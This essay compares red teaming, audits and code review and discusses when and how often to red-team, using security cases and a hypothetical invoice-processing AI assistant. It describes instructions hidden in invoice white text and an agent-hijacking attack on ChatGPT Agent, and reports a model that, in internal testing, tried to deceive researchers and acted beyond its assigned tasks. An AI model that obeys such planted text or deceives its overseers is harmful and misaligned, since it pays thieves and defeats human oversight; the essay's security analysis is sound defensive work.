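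An important weakness of the comparison is that Smith and colleagues did not put the products through certification. They compared their attacks with the written tests, and they looked for ways to misuse features that the criteria covered. Their results are good evidence that a certified product could have serious flaws, but they cannot show what the certification tests would have found that the attackers missed. Austin reports in *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems* (2011) that OpenEMR had since received its certificate, but does not say whether its developers had repaired the flaws first.

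### Counting flaws by method

Austin also compared four ways of looking for flaws in OpenEMR and in Tolven eCHR, another medical-records system. In exploratory testing, people use their experience to decide how to attack the software. In systematic testing, they follow a written test plan. Automated penetration testing uses a program to attack the running software, and static analysis uses a program to examine the code without running it.

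Of these methods, exploratory testing is closest to red teaming, although nobody in this study played a particular adversary. The systematic test plan is closer to an audit. The table gives the counts for the other three methods, excluding alerts from the automated tools that people checked and found to be false alarms.

| System | Method | Hours of human work | Alerts to check | Real flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
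| OpenEMR | Exploratory testing | 30 | None | 12 |
| OpenEMR | Automated penetration testing | 10 | 735 | 710 |
| OpenEMR | Static analysis | 40 | 5,036 | 1,321 |
| Tolven eCHR | Exploratory testing | 15 | None | 0 |
| Tolven eCHR | Automated penetration testing | 1 | 37 | 22 |
| Tolven eCHR | Static analysis | 18 | 2,315 | 50 |

The flaw counts exaggerate the advantage of automated tools over human attackers. Of the 1,321 flaws that static analysis found in OpenEMR, 984 were places where an attacker could insert a database command. OpenEMR ran all its database queries through one custom routine that did not check its input properly, so these could reasonably be counted as a single flaw. Of the 710 flaws that automated penetration testing found, 467 were leaks of system information. The people who attacked OpenEMR freely found 12 flaws, but they had exploited every one. The hours also leave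 out the time that the automated tools ran unattended.

Austin found almost no individual flaws with more than one method. Systematic testing found the most design flaws, such as a missing permission check, and static analysis found the most coding mistakes. In *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, Austin, Holmgreen and Williams (2013) added a third medical-records system, PatientOS, and again found that each method missed most of the flaws the others found. They also found systematic testing more effective than exploratory testing, so working from a good list prepared in advance can be more effective than relying on an attacker's instinct.

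The overlap between what two methods find gives a rough idea of how many flaws remain. If the methods find a and b flaws, and m of these are the same, a standard estimate of the total is a × b / m. For example, if one method finds 100 flaws and another finds 50, with 25 in common, the estimated total is 100 × 50 / 25 = 200. Together the methods have found 125 different flaws, so about 75 remain. If they had only one flaw in common, the estimated total would be 5,000.

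That estimate would be far less reliable than it appears for the medical systems. The formula assumes that the two methods work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Static analysis and human testers look for different things, so their findings would overlap very little even if together they had found every flaw. Low overlap shows that using only one method is risky, but it doesn't show how many flaws are left after using several.

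*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on a larger system, the medical-records software OpenMRS, which has nearly four million lines of code. Static analysis again found the most flaws, and each method again found some that the others missed. But this time exploratory testing found more severe flaws, and the manual methods found about as many flaws per hour as the automated ones, or more. Because the ranking by speed did not hold up, managers should be wary of choosing a method by its flaws per hour, especially since both studies came from the same university.

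### Whether anyone notices

These comparisons all concern flaws in a product, and none tested whether the people responsible for it would detect an attack and stop it. Blaze and colleagues thought that California's audit procedures might catch some attacks on the Sequoia system, but that others would be hard to detect afterwards even with rigorous audits. To test this, someone would have had to attack a county's equipment while its election staff were at work.

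CISA's red-team assessments are meant to answer this kind of question. In the assessment reported in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, a US critical infrastructure organisation asked CISA to test its defences, which took the agency's team about three months. Some of the published advice, such as eliminating default passwords and requiring more than a password from privileged users, could have come from an ordinary audit.

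A long exercise against a working organisation can also measure things that a policy document doesn't show. Suppose the building-supplies firm has a written rule that someone must investigate every fraud alert within an hour. An auditor can read the rule and check how staff handled last year's alerts, but an attack that never triggered an alert leaves no record to sample. A red team knows what it did and when, so it can compare its log with the firm's and see which steps nobody noticed. Eligible Receiver exposed this kind of problem at the Pentagon.

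### How far these cases generalise

Red teams seem best at showing that an attacker can combine weaknesses to cause real harm, and at testing whether people notice the attack. Code reviewers are better placed to find flaws that run through a whole design or leave no visible sign, as in the Swiss proofs. Auditors can establish whether required safeguards exist and whether people follow the rules, but the medical-records case shows how much they can miss when the criteria or tests are weak.

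The evidence for this division of labour is thin. The cases differed in product, time spent and the skills of the people involved, and none of the comparisons randomly assigned equally skilled teams to different methods. If only web programmers had examined the Swiss Post code, they might well have missed the cryptographic flaws, and code reading would seem much less effective. The sample is also biased towards flawed systems, because an examination that finds serious flaws in voting machines makes the news, while one that finds nothing may never be published.

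There is no well-known case in which one team attacked an AI system, another audited it, and both published findings detailed enough to compare. The tests of ChatGPT Agent show what skilled attackers can find, but not what an auditor with full access to OpenAI's records would have found in the same time. The older cases may be a poor guide to AI, because a language model's behaviour isn't set out in readable source code as a voting machine's is. An auditor can read the software around the model and the records of its training, but neither would necessarily reveal that the model obeys instructions hidden in an invoice.

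## When to start: before, during or after design

When a red team starts early, its findings are easier to act on but harder to prove. Counties were already using Sequoia's voting system in elections when the California teams traced its weaknesses to the design. Someone who had read the plans years earlier could have objected to putting identical keys in every machine while that was still easy to change. But there would have been no machine to attack, so the company could have dismissed the objection as speculation.

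### What a red team can do at each stage

Majumdar and colleagues divide an AI system's life into seven stages and want red teams active in all of them. The table applies their stages to the building-supplies firm's invoice assistant, with invented examples.

| Stage | What the red team challenges | What it might find at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Whether the problem needs AI, and who might misuse the result | Twelve suppliers send most of the invoices and could use an ordinary web form |
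| Design | How the parts, the flow of data and the human oversight could fail | The assistant can add suppliers, so one email could both create an account and request a payment to it |
| Data | Where the data come from, and who could tamper with them | The past invoices that serve as examples of normal bills include some from a supplier that has overcharged for years |
| Development | The code, the borrowed components and the developers' own tools | A freelance programmer's laptop holds the password to the bank link |
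| Deployment | How the system copes with real users, heavy loads and breakdowns | When the delivery records are offline, payments go through unchecked |
| Maintenance | Whether anyone would notice gradual changes | The AI company updates the model, which then misreads some dates |
| Retirement | What remains after the owner switches the system off | The old mailbox still accepts invoices, and the bank link still works |

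During inception and design, the team has only documents and ideas, but these are enough to find some flaws. Anyone who sees the $5,000 approval limit in the plan can ask what happens if a supplier sends ten invoices for $4,900, and the firm can then apply the limit to each supplier's monthly total. Instructions hidden in invoices are harder to assess on paper. A reviewer can guess that the model might follow them, but only tests on a working model can show how often it does.

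Majumdar and colleagues also want the owners to state at inception what the system must never do. For example, the firm might write that the assistant must never pay an account that no employee has checked. This rule takes almost no effort to write, and it gives later testers a clear definition of a successful attack. Majumdar and colleagues also want the design to include monitoring and controls from the start. They argue for the seven stages but do not test whether projects that follow them end up safer.

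### Red teaming a design on paper

Design assurance, one of Sandia's eight types of red teaming, needs no working system. The red team typically models an adversary who wants to defeat the system's mission. Robbins and colleagues write that the greatest benefits often come from assessing prototypes or even early design documents. A penetration test usually needs a working system, and it covers only what an attacker could do at the time of the test.

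Suppose the assistant's developers have a four-page plan and a diagram. The red team picks an adversary, such as the dishonest supplier, and follows an invoice through the diagram from the supplier's email to the bank. At each step, the team asks what the supplier controls and what the next component accepts without checking. The plan lets the assistant add new suppliers, so an email can determine who gets paid. The team suggests having a clerk add suppliers instead, and the developers change one line of the plan. The team then repeats the exercise with another adversary.

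Robbins and colleagues advise managers to bring the red team into design reviews and planning, and to consider adversaries beyond those identified at the start of the project. They also recommend repeating the assessment during design and implementation. Each extra adversary or repetition adds to the cost.

A finding on paper is still a prediction, and people can easily misjudge it. Pacific Design Engineering noticed the constant encryption keys in Sequoia's machines and still called the system secure. A rough prototype can settle some disagreements about a finding. If the developers doubt that a model would obey instructions in white text, they can paste some into a test invoice the same afternoon.

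A team that spends months in design meetings may also start to defend a design it helped shape. The firm could reduce this risk by having different people attack the finished assistant. Sandia's advice also comes from a laboratory that carries out such assessments. It is based on experience, and Robbins and colleagues give no figures comparing early assessments with late ones.

### The pre-mortem

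Majumdar and colleagues recommend holding a pre-mortem before development begins. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised this method in a 2007 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. A group that knows the plan assumes that the project has already failed and works back to the causes. At the building-supplies firm, it could go like this:

1. The director tells the group that it is two years from now and the firm has abandoned the assistant after a disaster.
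2. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure.
3. Everyone reads out one reason at a time until the lists run out.
4. The group picks the most serious reasons and changes the plan to deal with them.

A clerk might write that managers got tired of approving payments and began to click "yes" automatically. The warehouse manager might write that drivers entered deliveries a day late, so the assistant refused genuine invoices until someone turned the check off. Either of them might have kept quiet about the director's favourite project in an ordinary meeting, but in a pre-mortem the director has asked for reasons the project could fail, so giving one isn't disloyal.

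The method takes an hour or two and needs no specialists, but it produces only guesses. The group may not know that a model can read white text, and may think only of accidents, since most people have little practice in planning a fraud. Inviting someone who has investigated invoice fraud would help, and would bring the exercise closer to Sandia's adversary-based definition of red teaming.

### Before the money is committed

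People find it harder to accept criticism of a project after they have staked money and reputations on it. Representatives of US Joint Forces Command told the Defense Science Board that red teams needed to be involved earlier in developing concepts and designing experiments, before large sums "(and therefore egos / careers)" were committed. The command ran Millennium Challenge 2002. By the time Van Riper's force sank the fleet, the command had committed so many people and so much money that stopping to rethink the concept would have been very awkward.

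The board agreed that organisations too often call in red teams only after major problems have arisen or after they have spent too much, when changing direction is more painful. Findings that come well after the design stage can still be useful. In one example from the Air Force's red team, its data led officials to limit initial production, and a later upgrade produced a better product. Officials could still act on the finding because they had not yet built everything.

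The Pentagon's weapons programmes are the best-documented case of starting late. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed security tests run from 2012 to 2017 on selected weapon systems. These were operational tests, which happen late in development and help officials decide whether to put a system into service. GAO found that nearly all the major programmes tested in those years had flaws that an adversary could use to compromise the mission.

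The attacks were often simple. A team of two got into one system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. On one system, testers caused a reboot to imitate an attack, and the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. The tests probably missed a lot, since most lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its system.

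GAO traced the problem to decisions made years before these tests. Before it chooses a new weapon, the Pentagon compares the possible systems by effectiveness, cost and risk. Officials told GAO that these comparisons had historically left out cybersecurity, so they did not consider whether one option would be easier to attack than another. Until a few years before the study, the main policy on requirements did not call for programmes to make surviving a cyberattack one of their most important requirements. Some programme offices then tried to avoid security tests by arguing that they had no security requirements to meet.

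GAO says the Pentagon probably has a whole generation of weapons that were designed without adequately considering cybersecurity, and that "bolting on" security late is harder and more expensive than designing it in. It gives no figures, but it describes one programme in which late repairs could be difficult because the system was so complex. Officials were supposed to install software patches within 21 days of release, but fully testing a patch could take months.

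The study is good evidence that late testing finds serious flaws in systems built without security in mind, but weaker evidence for early red teaming, because GAO did not compare these systems with similar ones that red teams had examined at the design stage. Some of the flaws also had little to do with timing. Several systems still used the default passwords of commercial software, which someone could have changed at any stage. Earlier testing also helps only if someone acts on the results. In one programme, the developers had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and officials blamed an error by the contractor.

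In its follow-up, GAO (2021) found that the Pentagon was doing more cyber testing, but that officials had awarded some contracts with no cybersecurity requirements and added only vague ones later. A contractor is responsible only for what the contract says, so a red team could help before the design exists by reading the draft contract and asking which attacks it would allow.

Oversight of the late tests has since been reduced too. The Pentagon office that oversees operational testing had 126 authorised civilian posts until May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut to 30. As of February 2026, its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on one faster route for buying weapons, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. GAO reports that the staff cuts limit the depth and breadth of the office's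 oversight. These figures cover weapons testing in general, not cybersecurity specifically. Still, it is now riskier for a programme manager to skip early security work and rely on a late test to catch any mistakes.

### The dangers of starting too early

The Defense Science Board, which complained about late red teams, also warned that using them "too early, with too heavy a hand" may lead people to write off promising ideas as failures. A new idea always has unanswered objections. Someone who heard the first proposal for the invoice assistant could have said, correctly, that a thief might trick it into paying him. The director might then have dropped the project before anybody thought of checking payments against a list of approved suppliers.

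The board's warning concerns both timing and how strongly the red team states its conclusions. An early red team that lists problems to solve does much less damage than one that recommends cancelling the project. It therefore seems sensible to ask for questions at the inception stage and leave recommendations on whether to continue until there is a prototype. Ideas with no plausible fix should be an exception, since asking whether the firm needs the assistant is useful only if the answer can be no.

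A red team that starts early may also have too little to test. Sandia gives an unknown operating environment as one reason to choose another kind of assessment instead. If the firm hasn't yet chosen a model, a bank connection or a list of tasks, the red team has to invent most of what it attacks, and the developers can fairly reply that they will build something else.

Military planners have found partial ways around this. The Navy's programme to protect its missile submarines based its assessments on physics and on what was technically and operationally feasible, not on cultural or geopolitical judgments about the enemy. A red team can use this approach before anyone knows who the enemy will be. The US Army set up an organisation in 1999 to describe the conditions its forces would face over the next two decades. The board considered such a description a better guide for developing forces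 than a list of specific threats. But the physics of sound in water changes much less than people's use of a new product, and nobody at the building-supplies firm could have calculated in advance that staff would start forwarding contracts to the assistant.

The general problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded in the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive.

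Red teaming can ease the first half of the dilemma, because some harmful uses can be predicted with serious effort. It works better for attacks than for broader social effects. A thief's aims are fairly obvious before the assistant exists, but it is much harder to predict how ten years of automated payments would affect the clerks' ability to spot a strange bill.

For the second half of the dilemma, Collingridge recommended choosing options that people can later correct. An early red team can apply this by asking which decisions will be hardest to reverse. If the firm puts its payment rules in a small separate program, it can change them in a day, but if it dismisses the clerks who used to pay the bills, it may need months to go back. The team can see that dismissing the clerks deserves more caution without having to predict the failure.

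### Do late repairs really cost more?

Much of the case for starting early depends on the claim that repairs get far more expensive with time. The software engineer Barry Boehm first reported this pattern in 1976, and his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* drew on data about large systems from IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) reproduces a version of his figures in which a requirements mistake that costs 1 unit to correct immediately costs 5 units during design, 10 during coding and 50 during testing. The reasoning is plausible, since one wrong sentence in a specification can lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code, along with wrong tests and manuals.

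The evidence that errors cost more to fix later is thinner than the claim's popularity suggests. Menzies and colleagues traced nearly every citation they found to Boehm's book or related work. A 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine sources for the rising cost of errors, but only Boehm's book was backed by data from real projects. Four of the others were fictitious examples.

Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their working time in minutes and recorded which phase each mistake arose in and which phase they removed it in. The table shows the results for mistakes that arose in the requirements. 90% of the repairs took no longer than the time in the last column.

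| Phase in which developers removed the mistake | Median minutes | 90th percentile, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 45 |
| Testing of single units | 10 | 40 |
| Testing of the combined parts | 33 | 95 |
| Testing of the whole system | 24 | 126 |

Late repairs took up to about three times as long as early ones, far less than 50 times. Repair times varied so much within each phase that even these differences could be noise. Only one late phase in the study stood out statistically. Mistakes from the planning phase took a median of 24 minutes to remove during unit testing, compared with 8 minutes in the first review. Menzies and colleagues divided all the time spent in a testing phase by the number of mistakes removed there. This tends to exaggerate the time late repairs take when a long test finds few mistakes, which makes the result more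 convincing.

However, these were mostly small projects. Half lasted 61 days or less, and the median team had six people. The data stop before delivery, so they leave out repairs to software that customers were already using. The study also did not account for how serious each mistake was, and about a quarter of the repairs were simple changes to documentation.

All 171 projects also followed the Team Software Process, a method that relies heavily on early reviews. The teams removed 44% of their mistakes before coding began. If those reviews caught the mistakes that would have been hardest to fix later, then late repairs took little effort partly because the teams started early. Menzies and colleagues suggest modern development methods and better tools as possible explanations for their result. They also accept that the old pattern may still hold for the basic architecture of a large system,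 such as the design of an aircraft carrier, even if it no longer applies to the software for the carrier's lifts.

Neither set of figures applies directly to security flaws in a design. Repairs with a median time of 13 minutes are usually small corrections. Repairing a design flaw means changing which parts of a system trust each other, and that can affect every part. The Californian and Swiss voting systems seemed to need such a redesign. These cases look more like Boehm's pattern, but they are well known because the flaws were so serious. Boehm's multipliers come from the computers and methods of the 1970s, so they are a poor basis for a budget today.

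Both sets of figures also measure only the cost of the repair. Changing the invoice assistant's approval rule might take a programmer an hour at any stage, but if a thief finds the gap first, the firm also loses whatever he steals.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the multiplier. Let q be the probability that the plan contains a serious design flaw, and d the probability that an early review would find it. Let E be the cost of repairing the flaw early, L the cost of dealing with it late (including any theft), and R the cost of the review. The review might also persuade the firm to drop a good project. Let f be the probability of that, and V the value of the project. The expected gain from the review is then:

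q × d × (L − E) − R − f × V

Suppose q = 0.3, d = 0.5, E = $2,000 and R = $5,000, and ignore the last term for now. If late repairs cost 50 times as much as early ones, L is $100,000 and the firm gains 0.15 × $98,000 − $5,000 = $9,700. If they cost three times as much, L is $6,000 and the firm loses $4,400. The review breaks even when late repairs cost about 18 times as much.

If the project is worth $100,000, a 10% chance of wrongly dropping it, which is the risk the Defense Science Board warned about, would turn the gain into a small loss even with the 50-fold multiplier.

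A $500 pre-mortem would break even at a multiplier of about four, even if it were only half as likely to find the flaw. Cheap early exercises are therefore easy to justify on almost any view of the evidence. An expensive early review needs a specific reason, such as a design that will be very hard to change or a flaw that could cause great harm before anyone fixes it.

### Testing AI models just before release

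AI companies do much of their red teaming after they have trained a model, when they have already spent a lot of money. Some of this delay is unavoidable, because engineers can't tell from the plans for a language model whether the trained model will deceive its testers. By contrast, an engineer can see from a voting machine's plans that every machine will have the same key.

A late test can still stop a release. OpenAI had planned to launch its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but on September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Citing The Wall Street Journal, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that during internal testing the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions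 beyond its assigned tasks. People had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, where these faults would do the most damage.

"Internal testing" can cover much more than red teaming, so it is unclear how much a red team contributed to the decision. The decision still contrasts with the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, none of which led a developer to withhold a model. It suggests that developers can sometimes accept bad news about a product they have already spent money on. But cancelling was relatively easy for OpenAI. According to Gangwar, it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. The decision would be much harder for a start-up whose only model failed a week before launch.

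Developers can do some of this work earlier by testing partly trained versions of a model, although a fault may appear only in the final one. They can also write down which results would block a release before training starts, because a strict standard is easier to set before anyone knows which model will fail it.

The building-supplies firm can't test its model during training, because another company trains it. Its best early opportunity is before it signs a contract, when rejecting a model would cost almost nothing. It could send the same 200 false invoices to three competing models and reject the worst one.

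## Whether red teaming should be continuous

Suppose the building-supplies firm picks the safest of the three models, and its developers fix every flaw the testers find. Six months later, the AI company updates the model, a programmer connects the assistant to the warehouse's stock system, and criminals begin sharing a new way to hide instructions in invoices. The testers' report is now out of date, because it covers neither the changed assistant nor the new attack.

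In *AI Red Teaming* (2024), a memo for the incoming US administration, the non-profit research organisation MITRE argued that repairs after a red-team exercise make an AI system "safer" only in the areas the team investigated, not "safe" in general. MITRE wanted federal agencies to keep red teaming their AI systems for as long as they used them.

Continuous red teaming is attack testing repeated throughout a system's life. The term covers at least four arrangements, which differ greatly in cost and in what they find.

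### Four kinds of continuous testing

| Arrangement | At the building-supplies firm | What it catches well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing team | Two employees attack the firm's systems all year | Flaws that take months of study to find | Oddities that the team has come to regard as normal |
| Tests triggered by change | Testers attack the assistant whenever its model, tools or permissions change | Flaws that the change introduced | New attacks on parts that nobody has changed |
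| Automated replay | A program sends 500 old attacks every night | Repaired flaws that come back | Any attack that is not on the list |
| Open bounty | The firm pays any outsider who reports a flaw under published rules | Unusual flaws that take rare skills to find | How the staff respond, and dull parts that nobody chooses to examine |

Replaying past attacks is usually the cheapest option. It suits AI systems because a supplier's update can undo a repair even if the firm changes nothing. If an instruction hidden in white text stopped working in March and works again in June, a nightly replay should reveal it the next morning.

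Tests triggered by change depend on somebody noticing the change. The firm knows when its own programmer adds a tool, but it may not hear about an update to a model it rents, so it should ask for notice in the contract. Small changes are harder to handle, because ten adjustments that each seem too minor to test can add up to a different system.

Bounties bring in people the owner would never have thought to hire. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* reports that Microsoft paid $20 million to 562 researchers in 64 countries in the year to June 2026. It received 2,531 eligible reports, so the average payment was about $8,000 a report. A year earlier it had paid $17 million to 344 researchers. Part of the growth came from extending the programme to third-party and open-source code, and part from a steep rise in AI-driven reports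 in the second half of the year. These figures measure researchers' activity, so they can't be used to judge whether the products became safer.

Bounty hunters also choose their own targets, and nobody keeps a record of what they ignore. The building-supplies firm would probably attract very few of them, and it could hardly invite strangers to send false invoices to its clerks.

A standing team is expensive, but it can pursue one attack for months, as a supplier with a two-year contract could.

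### How long a new flaw survives

Frequent tests are usually shallower than rare ones, so the firm has to choose between them. To compare them roughly, let T be the number of days between tests, d the probability that a single test finds a given flaw, and r the number of days the developers take to repair it.

A flaw that appears at a random moment waits an average of T/2 days for the next test. It takes 1/d tests on average to find it, which adds 1/d − 1 further intervals of T days. With the repair time, the flaw's average lifetime is:

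T/2 + T × (1/d − 1) + r = T × (1/d − 1/2) + r

A thorough yearly test that finds the flaw half the time (d = 0.5) leaves it in place for 365 × 1.5 ≈ 548 days before repair. A quick monthly test that finds it 20% of the time (d = 0.2) leaves it for 30 × 4.5 = 135 days. On these numbers, the firm does much better with the monthly test.

Testing after every change also helps. If the firm keeps its yearly test and adds an equally thorough one straight after each change, half of the flaws that changes introduce are removed at once. The average lifetime of all such flaws falls from 548 days to 274.

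The formula assumes that the repair works, that d stays constant and that nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. Above all, it assumes that repeated tests are independent, so each test has the same chance of finding the flaw however many have already missed it. By this formula, a nightly test with a 2% chance would find a flaw in about 50 days. That could be right if the program invents new attacks every night, but it is badly wrong if the program replays old attacks, since one that missed the flaw on Monday will usually miss it on Tuesday.

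Suppose the monthly test's 20% detection rate is an average over two kinds of flaw. Each test has a 50% chance of finding any given flaw of the first kind, which makes up 40% of flaws, and no chance of finding the other 60%. Flaws the test can find last an average of 45 days. The others last an average of 548 days if the only other test is the yearly one. The overall average is then nearly 350 days instead of 135. A firm that already tests every month may therefore gain more by changing its methods or its testers than by testing every week.

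### Two long-running military programmes

The US Navy's programme to protect its missile submarines has lasted since the early 1970s. In the mid-1980s its focus shifted from looking for weaknesses to evaluating the findings of the intelligence agencies, and by 2003 its recent work covered terrorism and security in port. The Defense Science Board attributes its long life to principles that hardly changed:

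- a strong and widely acknowledged national purpose;
- stable and adequate funding;
- highly competent people;
- access to the details of the submarine programme;
- independence to criticise;
- direct accountability to a senior official outside the submarine programme's management who has the power to correct problems;
- a strong relationship with the intelligence agencies, without being subordinate to them.

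Most of this list, which includes very little about how to attack a submarine, concerns money, staff and power. An organisation can easily take these away from a team that reports bad news.

The programme also shows how a system can become inadequate without changing. During the Cold War, a submarine needed to survive for hours, long enough to deter a nuclear exchange. Afterwards the Navy thought in terms of days or months. In 1980, planners could reasonably have dismissed the discovery of a way to locate a submarine after a week, but the same finding might have been serious in 2000.

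The programme had a second customer, the Navy's own submarine hunters, who could use what it learned about finding American submarines. This probably helped protect the programme's budget, since cutting it would have hurt two groups.

The National Research Council's *Responding to Capability Surprise* (2013) adds that the programme kept a network of outside specialists, the "Friends of SSBN", ready to work on unexpected problems. (SSBN is the Navy's abbreviation for a nuclear-powered submarine that carries ballistic missiles.) This let a small permanent staff call on many kinds of expertise without employing all the specialists.

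The Air Force Red Team covered a whole service instead of one type of vessel. It assessed concepts and technologies and did not usually play a particular enemy. The Defense Science Board reported that the team had the money and authority to run its own analyses and design its own field tests. The team used openly published literature, among other sources, to judge what future adversaries could build, then told the intelligence agencies what signs to look for. It was independent of the offices whose projects it examined, but also recommended improvements to those projects.

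Both programmes lasted a long time, but that doesn't prove they made anything safer. Most of the results are secret, and neither the board nor the National Research Council gives a count of flaws found and repaired. Both bodies also heard from programmes that still existed, which made it hard to compare these with similar programmes that had closed. The principles are best read as advice on keeping a red team running.

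The Navy relies on physics, but the National Research Council found little evidence that the naval red teams it heard from systematically used models of human and cultural behaviour. That gap would matter much more at the building-supplies firm, where many attacks depend on how clerks behave.

### Intervals and triggers in EU law

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires selected banks and other financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years, though supervisors can ask a firm to test more or less often. In these tests, testers attack live systems in the way the ECB's TIBER-EU framework describes. Firms covered by the Act's full testing rules must also test the systems behind their critical functions every year, usually by simpler methods.

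Even if a test every three years found 80% of flaws, by the formula a new flaw would last an average of 1,095 × 0.75 days, or about 821, before repair. The law's yearly tests are meant to catch ordinary flaws sooner. The three-yearly attack is more useful for testing whether a bank's defenders notice a capable intruder, because that ability changes more slowly than the bank's software.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, to conduct and document adversarial testing, but it doesn't specify how often. Companies that sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice agree to run lighter tests at trigger points, such as stages of training or changes in who can use the model. They also agree to update their risk report when something materially undermines its conclusions, for example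 when the model gains new tools. For their most capable models, they send the EU's AI Office an update at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model's capabilities and uses have not changed.

Each approach has a gap. A bank could replace its payment system a month after a full test and wait almost three years for the next one. An AI company decides for itself, at least at first, whether a change is material, and it has a commercial reason to decide that it isn't. The best rule would probably combine a trigger with a maximum interval, as the code partly does. But the code's six-month deadline is for updating a report, and a company could meet it with much less than a full red-team exercise.

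The case of ChatGPT Agent supports red teaming a system again when it gains new tools, and continuing to test it after release. The agent's browser and access to users' accounts made the agent-hijacking attack possible. According to OpenAI, the US government's testers had early access, which helped them understand the design, but they later attacked the released product.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested a different part of the same product, its safeguards against biological misuse. Its testers attacked the safeguards, OpenAI made repairs, and the testers attacked again. The collaboration produced more than a dozen detailed reports. These repeated rounds reduce T in the formula. OpenAI also repaired the hijacking route within one business day, which made r almost zero. A company that has to ship new parts to its customers could not make repairs nearly as fast.

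### Does searching use up the flaws?

Regular testing has a lasting benefit only if repairs noticeably reduce the number of flaws left for attackers to find. Repairing ten flaws makes an attacker's work much harder if the system has 20, but changes almost nothing if it has 20,000.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, used this point to question the whole practice of finding and publishing flaws in widely sold software. When a researcher publishes a flaw along with its repair, attackers learn about it too, and they can use it against everyone who is slow to install the repair. Call the cost of those attacks C. If the researcher stays silent, an attacker may find the same flaw with probability p. A few attackers then exploit it secretly, at a cost of S, before it becomes public and C follows anyway. Publishing reduces the expected cost of break-ins only if:

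p × (S + C) > C

For example, if the secret attacks would cost $1 million and the public ones $4 million, publishing is worthwhile only if p, the chance that an attacker finds the same flaw, is above 0.8. When there are a very large number of flaws, that chance is tiny.

Rescorla examined a public database of vulnerabilities to estimate that supply. If researchers were using up the flaws in a program, the rate of discovery should fall as the program ages. He found no clear fall for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped flaws by the year in which they first appeared, only those from 1999 showed a convincing decline. Even under assumptions that favoured depletion, finding half of the flaws took about two and a half years. He suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to installing patches faster and recovering from attacks.

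A firm that red-teams its own system is in a much better position than Rescorla's researcher. The building-supplies firm runs the only copy of its assistant and can repair it before telling anyone, so C is close to zero and finding the flaw reduces the expected cost of break-ins however small p is. The firm still has to decide whether the reduction is worth the testers' fees. Rescorla noted that private repairs change the calculation, and that searching for new classes of flaw may well be worthwhile.

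His database also had poor records of when each flaw first appeared. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter therefore traced flaws through the source code of 15 versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. Of the 140 flaws reported over the seven and a half years they studied, 87 were already in the code at the start. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

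Flaws can run out, but slowly. People took at least 2.6 years to report half of the original flaws, and a statistical model estimated that about a third remained at the end of the study period. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) used a smaller data set and estimated a faster decline that began earlier. Ozment later added a note telling readers to use the slower figures.

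Neither Rescorla nor Ozment and Schechter could measure how hard people were searching for flaws. If researchers lost interest in old OpenBSD code, reports would have fallen even if many flaws remained. In Rescorla's data, an increase in effort could have hidden a real fall in the number of flaws left to find.

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on Firefox. The number of known flaws per line of code fell over time in both. But the rate in newly written code rose and fell without a clear trend, so the developers were not reliably writing safer code than before. Half of the OpenBSD flaws lasted longer than 477 days, and a tenth lasted more than seven years. These findings are a strong reason to concentrate testing of a growing system on new code while still testing the old.

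New releases often have a quiet period that can make them look safer than they are. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) examined 700 releases of 38 popular products. In 431 of the releases, or 62%, it took longer to find the first flaw after release than to find the second after the first, even though one would expect people to find flaws fastest just after a release, when the easy ones are still there. The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days.

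Clark and colleagues attribute the delay to attackers needing time to learn how a product works. Releases that reused old code had shorter delays, which fits that explanation. However, the dates show when flaws were publicly reported, so some attackers may have found them earlier and kept them secret.

If the explanation is right, three months without an incident is weak evidence that a new product is secure. The owner's testers can use that time well, because they already know the system and the attackers don't. This favours testing at release rather than on a fixed date, which might fall after the quiet period ends.

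### AI models that find flaws

The studies of depletion describe a period when people did most of the searching. In early 2026 Firefox's developers began using Anthropic's AI models to look for security flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes their results. A search with Claude Opus 4.6 led them to fix 22 flaws in Firefox 148. An early version of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 that they fixed in Firefox 150.

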